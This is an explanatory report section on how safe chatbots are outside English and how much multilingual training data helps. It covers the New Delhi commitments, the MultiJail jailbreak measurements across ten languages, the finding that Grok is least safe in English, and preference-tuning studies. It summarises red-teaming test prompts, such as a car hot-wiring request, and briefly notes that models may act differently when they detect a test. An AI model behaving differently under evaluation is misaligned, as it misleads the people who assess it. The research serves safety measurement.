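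A model trained at home can make a government more independent even if it refuses harmful requests no better than a foreign model. The demand for sovereignty is therefore a reason to add more local-language data in general, but it is a reason to add safety data only if buyers ask for it. The demand also affects who has to supply the safety data. The developer of a new national model needs its own, while a country that builds on an American model, as Kratsios suggests, starts with whatever refusals the American developer taught it.

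### The New Delhi commitments

The summit also produced a public promise about languages. On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. The Asia Group, a consultancy, adds Amazon and Cohere, and its wording allows for other signatories.

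The companies committed to publishing aggregated statistics on how people use their systems and to testing in more languages. According to Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make 'New Delhi AI Impact Pledge'*, they will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and are free to choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems they prioritise. They will also work with local organisations on evaluations for under-represented languages. The Indian IT ministry mentions datasets, but says they are to "support evaluation", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

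A company could keep this promise without training a model on any new data. It could test one model in a few languages, on benchmarks it chose, and help a local group write more tests. These tests wouldn't have to be about safety. A test of how well a model summarises Marathi news would seem to count, since the stated aims are better performance and "high-quality experiences" for users around the world.

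Both commitments are voluntary. The companies promised the usage statistics by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, but Millennium Post reports no deadline for the language tests. The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that the official outcome left out many of the dangers people discussed at the summit. Bhatia and colleagues call the promise of multilingual tests "a massive step forward" but worry that it could turn into box-checking.

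Anthropic's work in India fits the language commitment well. The company is building tests of agricultural and legal tasks with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, with help from experts at Indian non-profits, and plans to publish them. But its training-data effort began about six months before the summit, so the commitments can't have prompted it.

### Legal duties

Olofsson concludes that no major jurisdiction bars companies from deploying a high-risk system that is reliable in one language and unreliable in others. She writes that the EU AI Act does not require high-risk systems to perform equally well in the languages of the people they serve. She adds that the question isn't addressed in South Korea's AI Basic Act or in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which she describes as the first binding international treaty on the subject.

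If she is right, no developer has a legal duty to buy safety data in any particular language. But she doesn't discuss US state laws or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so her conclusion is less well supported there. She is also looking for a demanding rule, one that requires comparable performance across languages. A law that never mentions languages could still lead developers to do safety work in more of them. For instance, if a developer has to assess foreseeable misuse, an assessment in English alone would be hard to defend.

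Indian rules on where companies keep data are much more specific. In late 2026 OpenAI began processing API data inside India. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI hires Pragya Misra to lead India, South Asia business development*, this should help financial technology companies, because India's central bank has long required local processing and storage. AI companies that sell to this sector therefore have a regulatory reason to care where their servers are, but Olofsson's survey contains no comparable reason for them to care how a model answers in Marathi.

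### Coverage, control and the market

Olofsson mainly criticizes companies and governments for treating exclusion as a shortage of data. She calls it a "dataset fallacy" to assume that people are included once their language appears in a training set. These communities usually have little say in how others collect, label or use the data. She contrasts this with Masakhane, a network of over 2,000 African researchers who hold that communities should decide what data represents them, own that data and control how it is used.

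Olofsson's argument is mostly about power, and it doesn't show that more data would fail to make models safer. A model could reliably refuse harmful requests in Hausa even if no Hausa speaker had any say over its training. Olofsson herself cites a test in which refusal rates fell by more than half in some West African languages, and more data might narrow that gap no matter who owned the data.

Olofsson's argument is stronger for labels. Someone has to decide whether a question about an ethnic group is curious or demeaning. If a developer's English-speaking staff decide, adding Hausa prompts will mostly extend their judgement to Hausa. Aakanksha and colleagues let native speakers make part of that decision. Olofsson would also want communities to have authority over how others share and reuse such data.

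The companies' projects in India address the complaint about coverage better than the one about control. Indian experts help write the tests, but the companies decide what to do with the results. Anthropic writes that its evaluations "will inform how we improve future models", which leaves the choice of improvements to Anthropic. Bhatia and colleagues want some tests to be fully independent of the companies. They also want companies to publish their own results and tell the communities they consulted what has changed.

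Schlaepfer doubts that companies will pay for enough data. He argues that competition draws money towards a few frontier models built for a few dominant languages, and that market forces are unlikely to redirect it. The companies' work in India is consistent with this, because they have started with widely spoken languages. Anthropic describes its ten Indian languages as among the most widely spoken in the country. OpenAI counts 22 official languages in India, at least seven of them with over 50 million speakers. A company with commercial motives has far less reason to work on a language with few speakers, or one whose speakers can't afford a subscription. Schlaepfer acknowledges that some laboratories are doing more research on low-resource languages, but he considers most of these languages underserved.

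He wants governments to use their bargaining power. A public broadcaster could let a developer use its archive on condition that the developer improves both performance and safety in the country's languages, and a ministry could put a similar condition into a contract. He also suggests that countries with related needs work together, because starting a separate programme in each would be impractical. Such a contract could require new training data or only a test result, but a government could enforce it, unlike the New Delhi commitments.

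## How much less safe are models outside English?

The safety gap between English and other languages depends heavily on the model. Some recent models give many more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, some show almost no difference, and a few are least safe in English.

In 2023 and 2024, several teams reported that chatbots were less safe outside English, especially in low-resource languages. According to *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study, Deng and colleagues made the first systematic comparison and found unsafe answers roughly three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Developers have since replaced those chatbots, so the ratio is a poor guide to current models.

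### A test of 61 configurations

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement. It covers 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, which the paper classes as closed. It uses Deng and colleagues' MultiJail test set, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese.

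The researchers ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration, or about 1.9 million answers in all. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers and agreed with its judgments 93% and 97% of the time.

| Family | Models | Unsafe answers across all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
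|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 4 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

The GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with earlier findings that models are less safe in low-resource languages. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages, and for these 22, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages.

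Nearly all the models are the cheaper or faster versions in their families, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for the flagship models of late 2026.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a model is weak, the prompts are hard or the translation is bad, so Zhang and colleagues use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. These methods estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, even when students answer different questions. The study treats each model configuration as a student, each prompt as a question and each safe answer as a correct one.

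The probability that configuration $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. Four of the symbols stand for the things that the team wants to separate:

- $\theta_j$ is the general robustness of the configuration. Higher means safer.
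- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt in English, meaning how hard it is to answer safely.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language. The team calls it the cross-lingual safety gap.

The other two parameters are $\delta_{jL}$, which raises or lowers a configuration's robustness in one language, and $\alpha_i$, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. For English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are zero.

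With invented values of $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 1.5$ and $\beta = -1$, the bracket equals 2.5 in English, so the model answers safely about 92% of the time. In Swahili, with $\delta = -0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the bracket drops to 1.8 and the safe share to 86%. If the Swahili prompt also has its own gap, say $\tau = 2$, the bracket drops to −0.2 and the safe share to 45%. A developer who saw a general drop might look at the model's Swahili training as a whole, but with a large $\tau$ it would make more sense to start with that prompt and its translation.

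The answers alone don't determine all these numbers. For example, raising $\gamma$ for Swahili by 0.5 and lowering every Swahili $\tau$ by 0.5 leaves every probability the same. So the team chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. For the other prompts, the method pulls $\tau$ towards zero unless there is clear evidence of a gap in the data.

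$\gamma$ and $\delta$ trade off in a similar way. The formula gives the same result whether Swahili is 0.5 harder or every model is 0.5 less robust in Swahili, so only the assumptions behind the estimates distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested their choice of anchors on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had a gap. When half of the prompts had a gap of realistic size, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. The individual gaps also depend on the baseline language. When they replaced English with each of the other nine languages in turn, the lists of the 100 largest gaps only partly overlapped. The finding about English depended less on the baseline, since English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

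### How much the language matters

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different facts predict whether an answer is safe. They held out a fifth of the data and used the rest to predict which of the held-out answers were safe. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

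| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average for the language | 0.529 |
| Average for the configuration | 0.701 |
| Average for the configuration in that language | 0.711 |
| Average for the prompt in that language | 0.894 |
| Full formula without $\tau$ | 0.887 |
| Full formula | 0.939 |

Predictions from the language alone are barely better than guessing, partly because the differences between languages for Grok and GPT are in opposite directions and partially cancel. But even when the configuration is known, adding the language raises the figure only from 0.701 to 0.711. The language matters more in combination with particular prompts, since including $\tau$ raises the figure from 0.887 to 0.939.

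These prompt-specific gaps are most common in the languages with the least digital text. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of prompts outside the anchor set were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune models on the prompts with the largest gaps, but they haven't tested whether this works better than fine-tuning on ordinary safety data.

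### Grok and the English reversal

Grok is the clearest case of a model being less safe in English. Its 16 configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference comes from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For the versions that reason first, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

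The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. With one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. English was also the least safe language in the study overall, but a different selection of models could easily have changed that. Grok supplied over a quarter of the configurations and had by far the highest failure rates.

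The team repeated the test with 53 configurations on part of XSafety, another translated test set. Again 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had dropped out. A fault in MultiJail is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole reversal, though the choice of prompts clearly affects which models show it.

Nobody has explained the reversal yet. Both test sets began as English prompts, which may be more natural, and so more effective, in English than in translation. But the GPT and Gemini models received the same MultiJail prompts, and none of their configurations was least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may be balancing helpfulness and safety differently.

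### Mistranslated test prompts

A bad translation can hide a safety gap between languages or create a false one. If the translation drops the harmful part of a request, a model may give a harmless answer and look safe without having refused anything. But if the judge still treats the prompt as harmful, it can count the same answer as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts in MultiJail. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible translations and another 66 with noticeable problems, together 11% of the prompts. The dataset's creators had described the translations as the work of native speakers.

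Mistranslation still explains little of the overall pattern, as translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. The automatic quality scores behind this estimate are unreliable and agree only weakly with native speakers' ratings. But those ratings were even more weakly related to the gaps.

Mistranslation matters in the extreme cases. Among the prompts with very large gaps, Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations. In one, an English question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm became a Bengali question about how to warm one up. Only 43% of the answers to the Bengali version counted as safe.

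Versions of this prompt account for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. They also distort the broader finding that gaps are larger for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.0. Without the seven versions of the car prompt, that average would be about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The higher averages for weapons and fraud don't depend on this prompt.

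Mistranslation may not fully explain the gap even for the car prompt. The Thai version isn't among the six severe mistranslations, yet its gap is nearly as large as the Bengali version's.

Some prompts don't fit another country's context even when they are translated well. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One, for example, mentions the FBI and American extradition law. With so few examples, Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a plausible contributing cause of the gaps.

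Some test prompts are also hardly harmful in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing such a prompt counts as safe, although it is an over-refusal.

### Answers that are harmless by accident

A model that doesn't understand a request can't give much dangerous help with it. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that text attacks on models that take both images and text typically succeeded more often in high-resource languages and less often in several low-resource ones. But the models also rarely refused in those low-resource languages, so the attacks probably failed because the models misunderstood the prompts. Improving such a model's command of a low-resource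 language could make it less safe, unless it also learned to refuse harmful requests in that language.

Failure to understand the language might also have produced the reversal in Grok, so Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed it. It found them in about 2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing them raised the unsafe rate in Javanese, the most affected language, from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about six points below English. The check only catches obvious failures, because any answer that engages with the content counts as understanding. However, the team also read 300 pairs of answers and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource languages.

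*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids free-text answers because ungrammatical ones can be mistaken for safe ones. It gives a model fixed answers to choose from and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. This shows which answer the model favours, but not whether a person who typed the request would get a usable answer.

Models also behave less consistently in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues found that in Javanese, Bengali or Swahili, models were more likely than in English to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. A test with a single answer per prompt can therefore find or miss a gap partly by chance. Results also depend on which model judges the answers. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the measured unsafe rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%.

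### Averages over languages

An average safety score across languages can hide one in which a model is very unsafe. Yong and colleagues show this with harmlessness scores from an earlier study of ten languages.

| Model | English | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
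| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT has the best average, but PaLM-2 is safer in its worst language than ChatGPT is in its own. Vicuna's score of 94.0 in English doesn't indicate how safe it is in Bengali. These models are old, and their scores are now useful mainly for showing how to report results.

Missing languages can also change a ranking. Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its average covers only eight languages. Vicuna averages 69.3 over all ten languages, but 78.9 over the eight for which both models have scores, which is higher than Llama-2's average.

 

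Combined scores have other weaknesses. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the same family of statistical methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They warn that benchmarks duplicate one another and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. If a model recognises a well-known English prompt more easily than its Javanese translation, the test could exaggerate the gap between the two languages, though nobody seems to have measured this.

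### What developers publish

Developers' documents are of little use for comparing the languages in which models are most and least safe. Yong and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 report gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to languages outside those eight, such as Indonesian.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* states that the single-request safety tests for Claude Opus 4.1 were in English only. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic later added a comparison between English and several low-resource languages, but it measured the accuracy of answers, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

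A third party's notes on Claude Mythos Preview describe the differences between the seven languages in its safety tests as minimal. But the tests leave out Thai, Vietnamese, Italian and the three low-resource languages in which Zhang and colleagues examined Grok (Swahili, Javanese and Bengali).

The short summaries of newer models on Anthropic's Transparency Hub don't break down safety results by language. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, and refers readers to the system card for the complete results.

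### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

The largest reported gaps involve low-resource languages, but the evidence for them varies in quality. Welo Data (2025), a company that sells data to AI developers, reported that prompts in low-resource languages can make a harmful response four to five times as likely. For hate and discrimination, the unsafe rate was below 10% in English and 40–50% in several of these languages. The figures come from a press release, and the company benefits if developers worry about the problem.

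Independent work also points to a serious gap in African languages. Some refusal rates fell by more than half in the West African test, and Olofsson describes UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 experts in six African countries. UbuntuGuard found that tests centred on English overestimate how safe models are in other languages. The experts wrote the questions for African settings, so the result doesn't depend on translations of American prompts.

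Unsafe answer rates differ widely between open models. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-32B gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in Chinese and 25.8% in Albanian, while Qwen-27B stayed below 0.5% in both. GPT models are most likely to be weak in Swahili and Javanese, although the versions Zhang and colleagues tested had low unsafe rates overall. For Grok, the first priority is improving safety in English.

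A language's name or resource level isn't enough to predict how much less safe a model will be in it than in English. Bengali was the least safe of ten languages for the early ChatGPT and for Vicuna, but the safest of ten for Grok. A developer who wants to know where more safety data might help has to test their own model, sampling several answers to each prompt and using translations checked by native speakers.

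## How much non-English data does ordinary instruction and preference tuning need?

In most experiments on ordinary chat, a few hundred examples in each of a few languages bring most of the benefit, provided the model learned those languages in pre-training. Mathematics can require thousands of examples per language, and low-resource languages depend more on having their own examples. These findings concern helpfulness and task skill, but they give a baseline for safety data. If teaching refusals requires far more examples, the extra need is specific to safety.

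### The "pinch" result

Researchers first studied the question for instruction tuning, which is SFT on a wide range of requests. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that 40 non-English examples made a clear difference. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model pre-trained on hundreds of languages, and 4,640 English requests and answers, which they machine-translated into 11 other languages. In the best-known run, they replaced 1% of the English examples with translated ones, fewer than four per language.

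To score a mixture in a given language, such as Finnish, the team also tuned a model on the full set in that language, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged which of the two models gave better answers. A score of 50 means the two are equally good. Replacing 1% of the English data with non-English data raised the non-English scores substantially. A model tuned on examples spread evenly over all 12 languages saw only a twelfth of the examples in each, but it did about as well as the single-language models, or better, in eight of the languages.

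Performance also improved in languages that had no tuning examples. In another experiment, the team tuned on up to six languages and tested on six others. The average score rose until the mix had three or four languages, then levelled off just below 50.

Even without the 40 examples, the model had considerable multilingual ability. No matter which single language the team tuned PaLM 2-S on, it answered in the language of the request. Even the weakest of these models, tuned only on Hindi, scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

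*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) used a less multilingual model, Llama 2 7B, whose pre-training text was over 90% English. It started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the answers' helpfulness on a six-point scale, and any answer in the wrong language got the lowest score. In high- and medium-resource languages, ratings rose sharply with the first 200 replacements and levelled off once the mix had three languages. Ratings for the 70-billion-parameter version levelled off at two languages.

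Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to reply in the user's language. Extra languages made little difference on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which Llama 2 had barely seen in pre-training, the tuned model replied in the right language but wrote mostly nonsense, so a few hundred conversations can teach a model which language to reply in but not how to write it.

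Both results are dated, because developers replaced PaLM 2 and Llama 2 long ago. Both studies also kept the total number of examples fixed, so adding a non-English example meant removing an English one.

### 220 training runs

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) added languages to the training data without removing examples in the languages already there. They trained five models on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, a total of 220 runs. The models were Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion, all pre-trained models with no post-training.

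One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 worked examples per language and a 250-problem test. The other was API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a command for another program. It had 3,174 examples per language, 150 of them held out for validation, and 399 test items. An answer counted as correct only if the program's name and every argument matched exactly.

Each language in a mixture contributed translations of the same examples. Adding Spanish to English therefore doubled the number of examples but added no new maths problems. The mixtures covered up to ten languages, and the team tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which was never in the training data.

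The table compares models trained on English plus one other language with models trained on English alone. A win means the bilingual model was more accurate, and the gains are medians in percentage points.

| Test language | Bilingual model wins | 95% interval | Gain, API calls | Gain, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.0% | 59.8–85.8% | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| The added language | 87.5% | 73.9–94.5% | 9.27 | 8.4 |
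| Other non-English languages | 74.4% | 67.1–80.5% | 3.38 | 1.6 |

The gain in the added language is large, as expected. The other two rows show gains in other languages, for instance in English or Swahili after adding Bengali examples, but these are small. In mathematics, 1.6 points is four problems out of 250, and in API calls, 0.88 points is three or four items out of 399.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The 75% for English is 30 wins in 40 comparisons, but those comparisons share only ten English-only runs, one for each model and task. A single run that turned out badly by chance could produce four wins.

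It is also unclear how much of the English gain comes from the second language itself. The mixtures differ only in their languages, so no run tests whether rewording the same maths problems in English would also have helped.

Adding more languages mostly helped or did no harm. Low-resource languages kept improving as the mix grew, while high-resource ones levelled off. In a regression over all the results, having the test language in the training data was associated with roughly nine points higher accuracy. Apart from that effect, going from one training language to ten was associated with an increase of less than four points.

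Dhaliwal and colleagues then tested whether a varied mix could make up for leaving a language out. For the largest model in each family, they compared a nine-language mix that lacked the test language with a bilingual mix that included it. In Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language mix matched or beat the bilingual mix every time. In Bengali and Swahili, it matched the bilingual mix in 62.5% of cases and did worse in the rest. "Matched" means that a statistical test found no difference, which is more likely with only a few hundred test items. A developer who wants a model to work well in Swahili should therefore still include some Swahili data.

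### Replacing English data or adding to it

Suppose a developer has 10,000 English examples and wants the model to work in Hindi. They could replace 2,000 of the English examples with Hindi ones, which keeps training compute the same. But if the model's English then gets worse, the cause could be either the missing English examples or the presence of Hindi. If the developer instead keeps all the English examples and adds 2,000 Hindi ones, training takes more compute, but only the presence of Hindi could explain worse English.

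This difference explains part of the disagreement between the early studies and the 220 runs. Shaham and colleagues saw English scores fall as they reduced the English data, to under 400 examples in their most even mixture. Dhaliwal and colleagues usually saw English improve when they kept the full English set and added one other language. The same may happen in pre-training, where *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that English performance closely tracks the number of English tokens.

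The studies also measured different things. The early ones rated open-ended chat, where a model that replies in the wrong language fails outright and a little data fixes the problem. The 220 runs scored exact answers, which leave more room for gradual improvement. Dhaliwal and colleagues never varied the number of examples per language, so their results don't show that 10,000 are necessary. Fewer might have produced most of the gain.

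Mixing languages can still be the better choice when the amount of computation is fixed. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* that one model tuned on several languages did as well as or better than separate models tuned for each language with the same amount of computation.

### How many examples per language

In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) kept 10,000 English examples in the training data and added between 0 and 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o rated the answers to general instructions from 1 to 5, again giving the lowest score to replies in the wrong language. The ratings below are averages over eight languages, including three that were not in the training data (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese).

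| Examples per added language | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 7B | 3.64 | 3.71 | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.01 | 2.95 |
| Aya 23 35B | 4.26 | 4.34 | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.29 |

The 7B model stopped improving at about 400 examples per language, and summarisation followed the same pattern. Mathematics needed roughly 5,000 examples per language, which was the most the team tried, so more might have helped. The 35B model gained little from any amount, because English-only tuning had already brought it close to its best. Llama 3.1 started lower and gained more, which the team attributes to there being less multilingual text in its pre-training data.

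Small differences in this table mean little. The paper reports three sets of results for the 7B model with English data only. These should be equivalent, but their averages range from 3.64 to 3.74, a spread over a third the size of the largest gain for this model.

The choice of languages also mattered. The 7B model's rating in Arabic rose from 3.33 to 3.62 with 5,000 Japanese and 5,000 Chinese examples, but fell from 3.45 to 3.24 with the same amounts of Spanish and French. Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that examples in Latin script do too little for languages in other scripts, at least for chat and summaries. But in mathematics, the Latin-script mix worked slightly better for all languages. The 7B model also improved in languages it wasn't trained on, but remained worse in them than in the trained ones.

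A more recent study supports the idea that a modest amount of data per language can be enough if the rest of the mix is large. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) taught a 3.35-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning in the user's language. For most of 44 languages, they used at most 5,000 translated reasoning examples each. The final model reasoned in the right language over 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some with no reasoning examples. But the mix also had about two million English reasoning examples and 4.9 million ordinary multilingual ones, and the team found that hard mathematics still depended on the English data.

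### When languages get in each other's way

A model has a limited number of parameters, so training it on one language could make it worse in another, an effect called interference. Dhaliwal and colleagues saw this clearly only on API calls in their smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, whose accuracy on that task rose until the training mix had four or five languages and then fell slightly. Mofakhami and colleagues found no interference as they added languages, and their jointly trained model transferred better than separate models for each region.

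Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, tuned 52 versions of BLOOM, an open model with 7 billion parameters, starting with one language and adding one more for each version. Average accuracy tended to rise on two reasoning tests and fluctuated on a third. It dropped noticeably on all three when they added Korean, although nothing seemed wrong with that training run. Because they added the languages in one fixed order, the effect of having more languages is hard to separate from the effect of particular ones. Quechua, which was in neither the pre-training nor the tuning data, hardly benefited from the other languages.

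Different tasks can also interfere with each other. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained the 7B model on chat, summaries and mathematics together, its maths scores became erratic and their peak fell by 8%, while the 35B model showed neither problem. Safety data is always mixed with data for many other tasks, so results from single-task training may be too optimistic for small models.

### Preference pairs

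Preference training shows a similar pattern, but the training method matters more. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started with Aya 23 8B, which had already gone through SFT in 23 languages. They compared training on 50,000 English preference prompts with training on the same total spread over five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese).

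They trained on each dataset with two methods, DPO and RLOO. With DPO, the model learned from fixed pairs of answers that other models had written. With RLOO, an online form of RLHF, the model wrote two answers to each prompt during training and learned to favour the higher-scoring one.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the original model. The table covers only languages that were not in the preference data.

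| Preference data | Method | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. With RLOO, training on four extra languages raised the win rate on untrained languages by 8.6 points. The set of untrained languages differs slightly between the two runs (22 for English-only training and 18 for the five-language mix), but the average over all 23 languages rose by almost as much, from 46.4% to 54.4%. These averages also imply a win rate of only about 53% on the five trained languages, so the untrained ones did at least as well. With DPO, the extra languages hardly helped the untrained ones.

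In preference tuning too, it matters whether non-English data replaces English data or is added to it. When Dang and colleagues spread the 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages, only about 2,200 were in English, and DPO's English win rate was 44.5%, compared with 52.0% after English-only training. That drop amounts to only 15 of the 200 English test prompts. With 10,000 prompts in every language, the win rate rose to 57.5%. RLOO improved in English even when the total stayed fixed, so replacing English data doesn't always hurt English performance.

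Later work suggests that online training itself may not explain RLOO's advantage over DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (*CroCo*, 2026) had two models write 64 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and built DPO pairs from each model's own answers. DPO on these pairs worked, and an online version did no better. Using answers from other models reduced the benefit. RLOO may therefore have outperformed DPO in the earlier study partly because it trained the model on its own answers, while DPO had to use other models' answers.

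*CroCo* reports modest gains from multilingual DPO. The 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores changed by −1.3 to +1.2 points in seven languages, and one judge preferred its open-ended answers to the original model's in 54–58% of comparisons. The gains were smaller with a second judge, which preferred the original 3-billion-parameter model to the tuned one in Danish and English.

SFT on translated data did much worse in the same tests, lowering the larger model's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points when the data covered all seven languages. The 220 runs seem to contradict this result, possibly because Dhaliwal and colleagues started with pre-trained models and tested the task they had just taught, while *CroCo* further trained finished assistants and tested their general abilities. Translated examples may work well in the original post-training mix but do harm when added later. Mofakhami and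 colleagues likewise got better results from mixing all their data than from adding languages in a separate stage.

Preference pairs don't necessarily need human judgments in each language. The reward model in *CroCo* was trained only on English preferences, on top of a multilingual base model. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an English DPO model's own probabilities to rank answers in other languages, and reports that this greatly reduces the need for multilingual preference data. In most of the languages *CroCo* could compare, a ready-made 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored below the 9-billion-parameter model that *CroCo* started from. Because the method was tested on a different model, the gap may have little to do with the method itself.

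### Model size, translated data and safety

The largest model in the 220 runs has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Results for larger models (35 billion parameters in one study and 70 billion in another) suggest that bigger models need less non-English data for chat. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026), the most recent evidence, tuned nine models of up to 32 billion parameters on 502,818 examples in five European languages. These models were competitive with models tuned on larger mixes. The study compared different datasets rather than different amounts of the same data, so it doesn't show whether half as many examples would have worked as well.

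Nearly all of these studies rely on translated training data, and most of their tests are translated too. Kew and colleagues found no significant difference between translated conversations and ones written by native speakers, but only for chat with Llama 2. Dang and colleagues took their chat prompts from a set whose creators had left out cultural and geographical references. A model could do well on those prompts without any information about local groups, laws or institutions, so these results can't show how much localized data a model needs.

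Apart from Baiamonte and colleagues, who report a clear advantage on safety tasks, none of these studies measured how often a model answers harmful requests. An average helpfulness rating can level off at 400 examples per language while the model still gives dangerous answers to a small share of harmful prompts, because a few bad answers barely change the average.

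## How much non-English safety data is needed?
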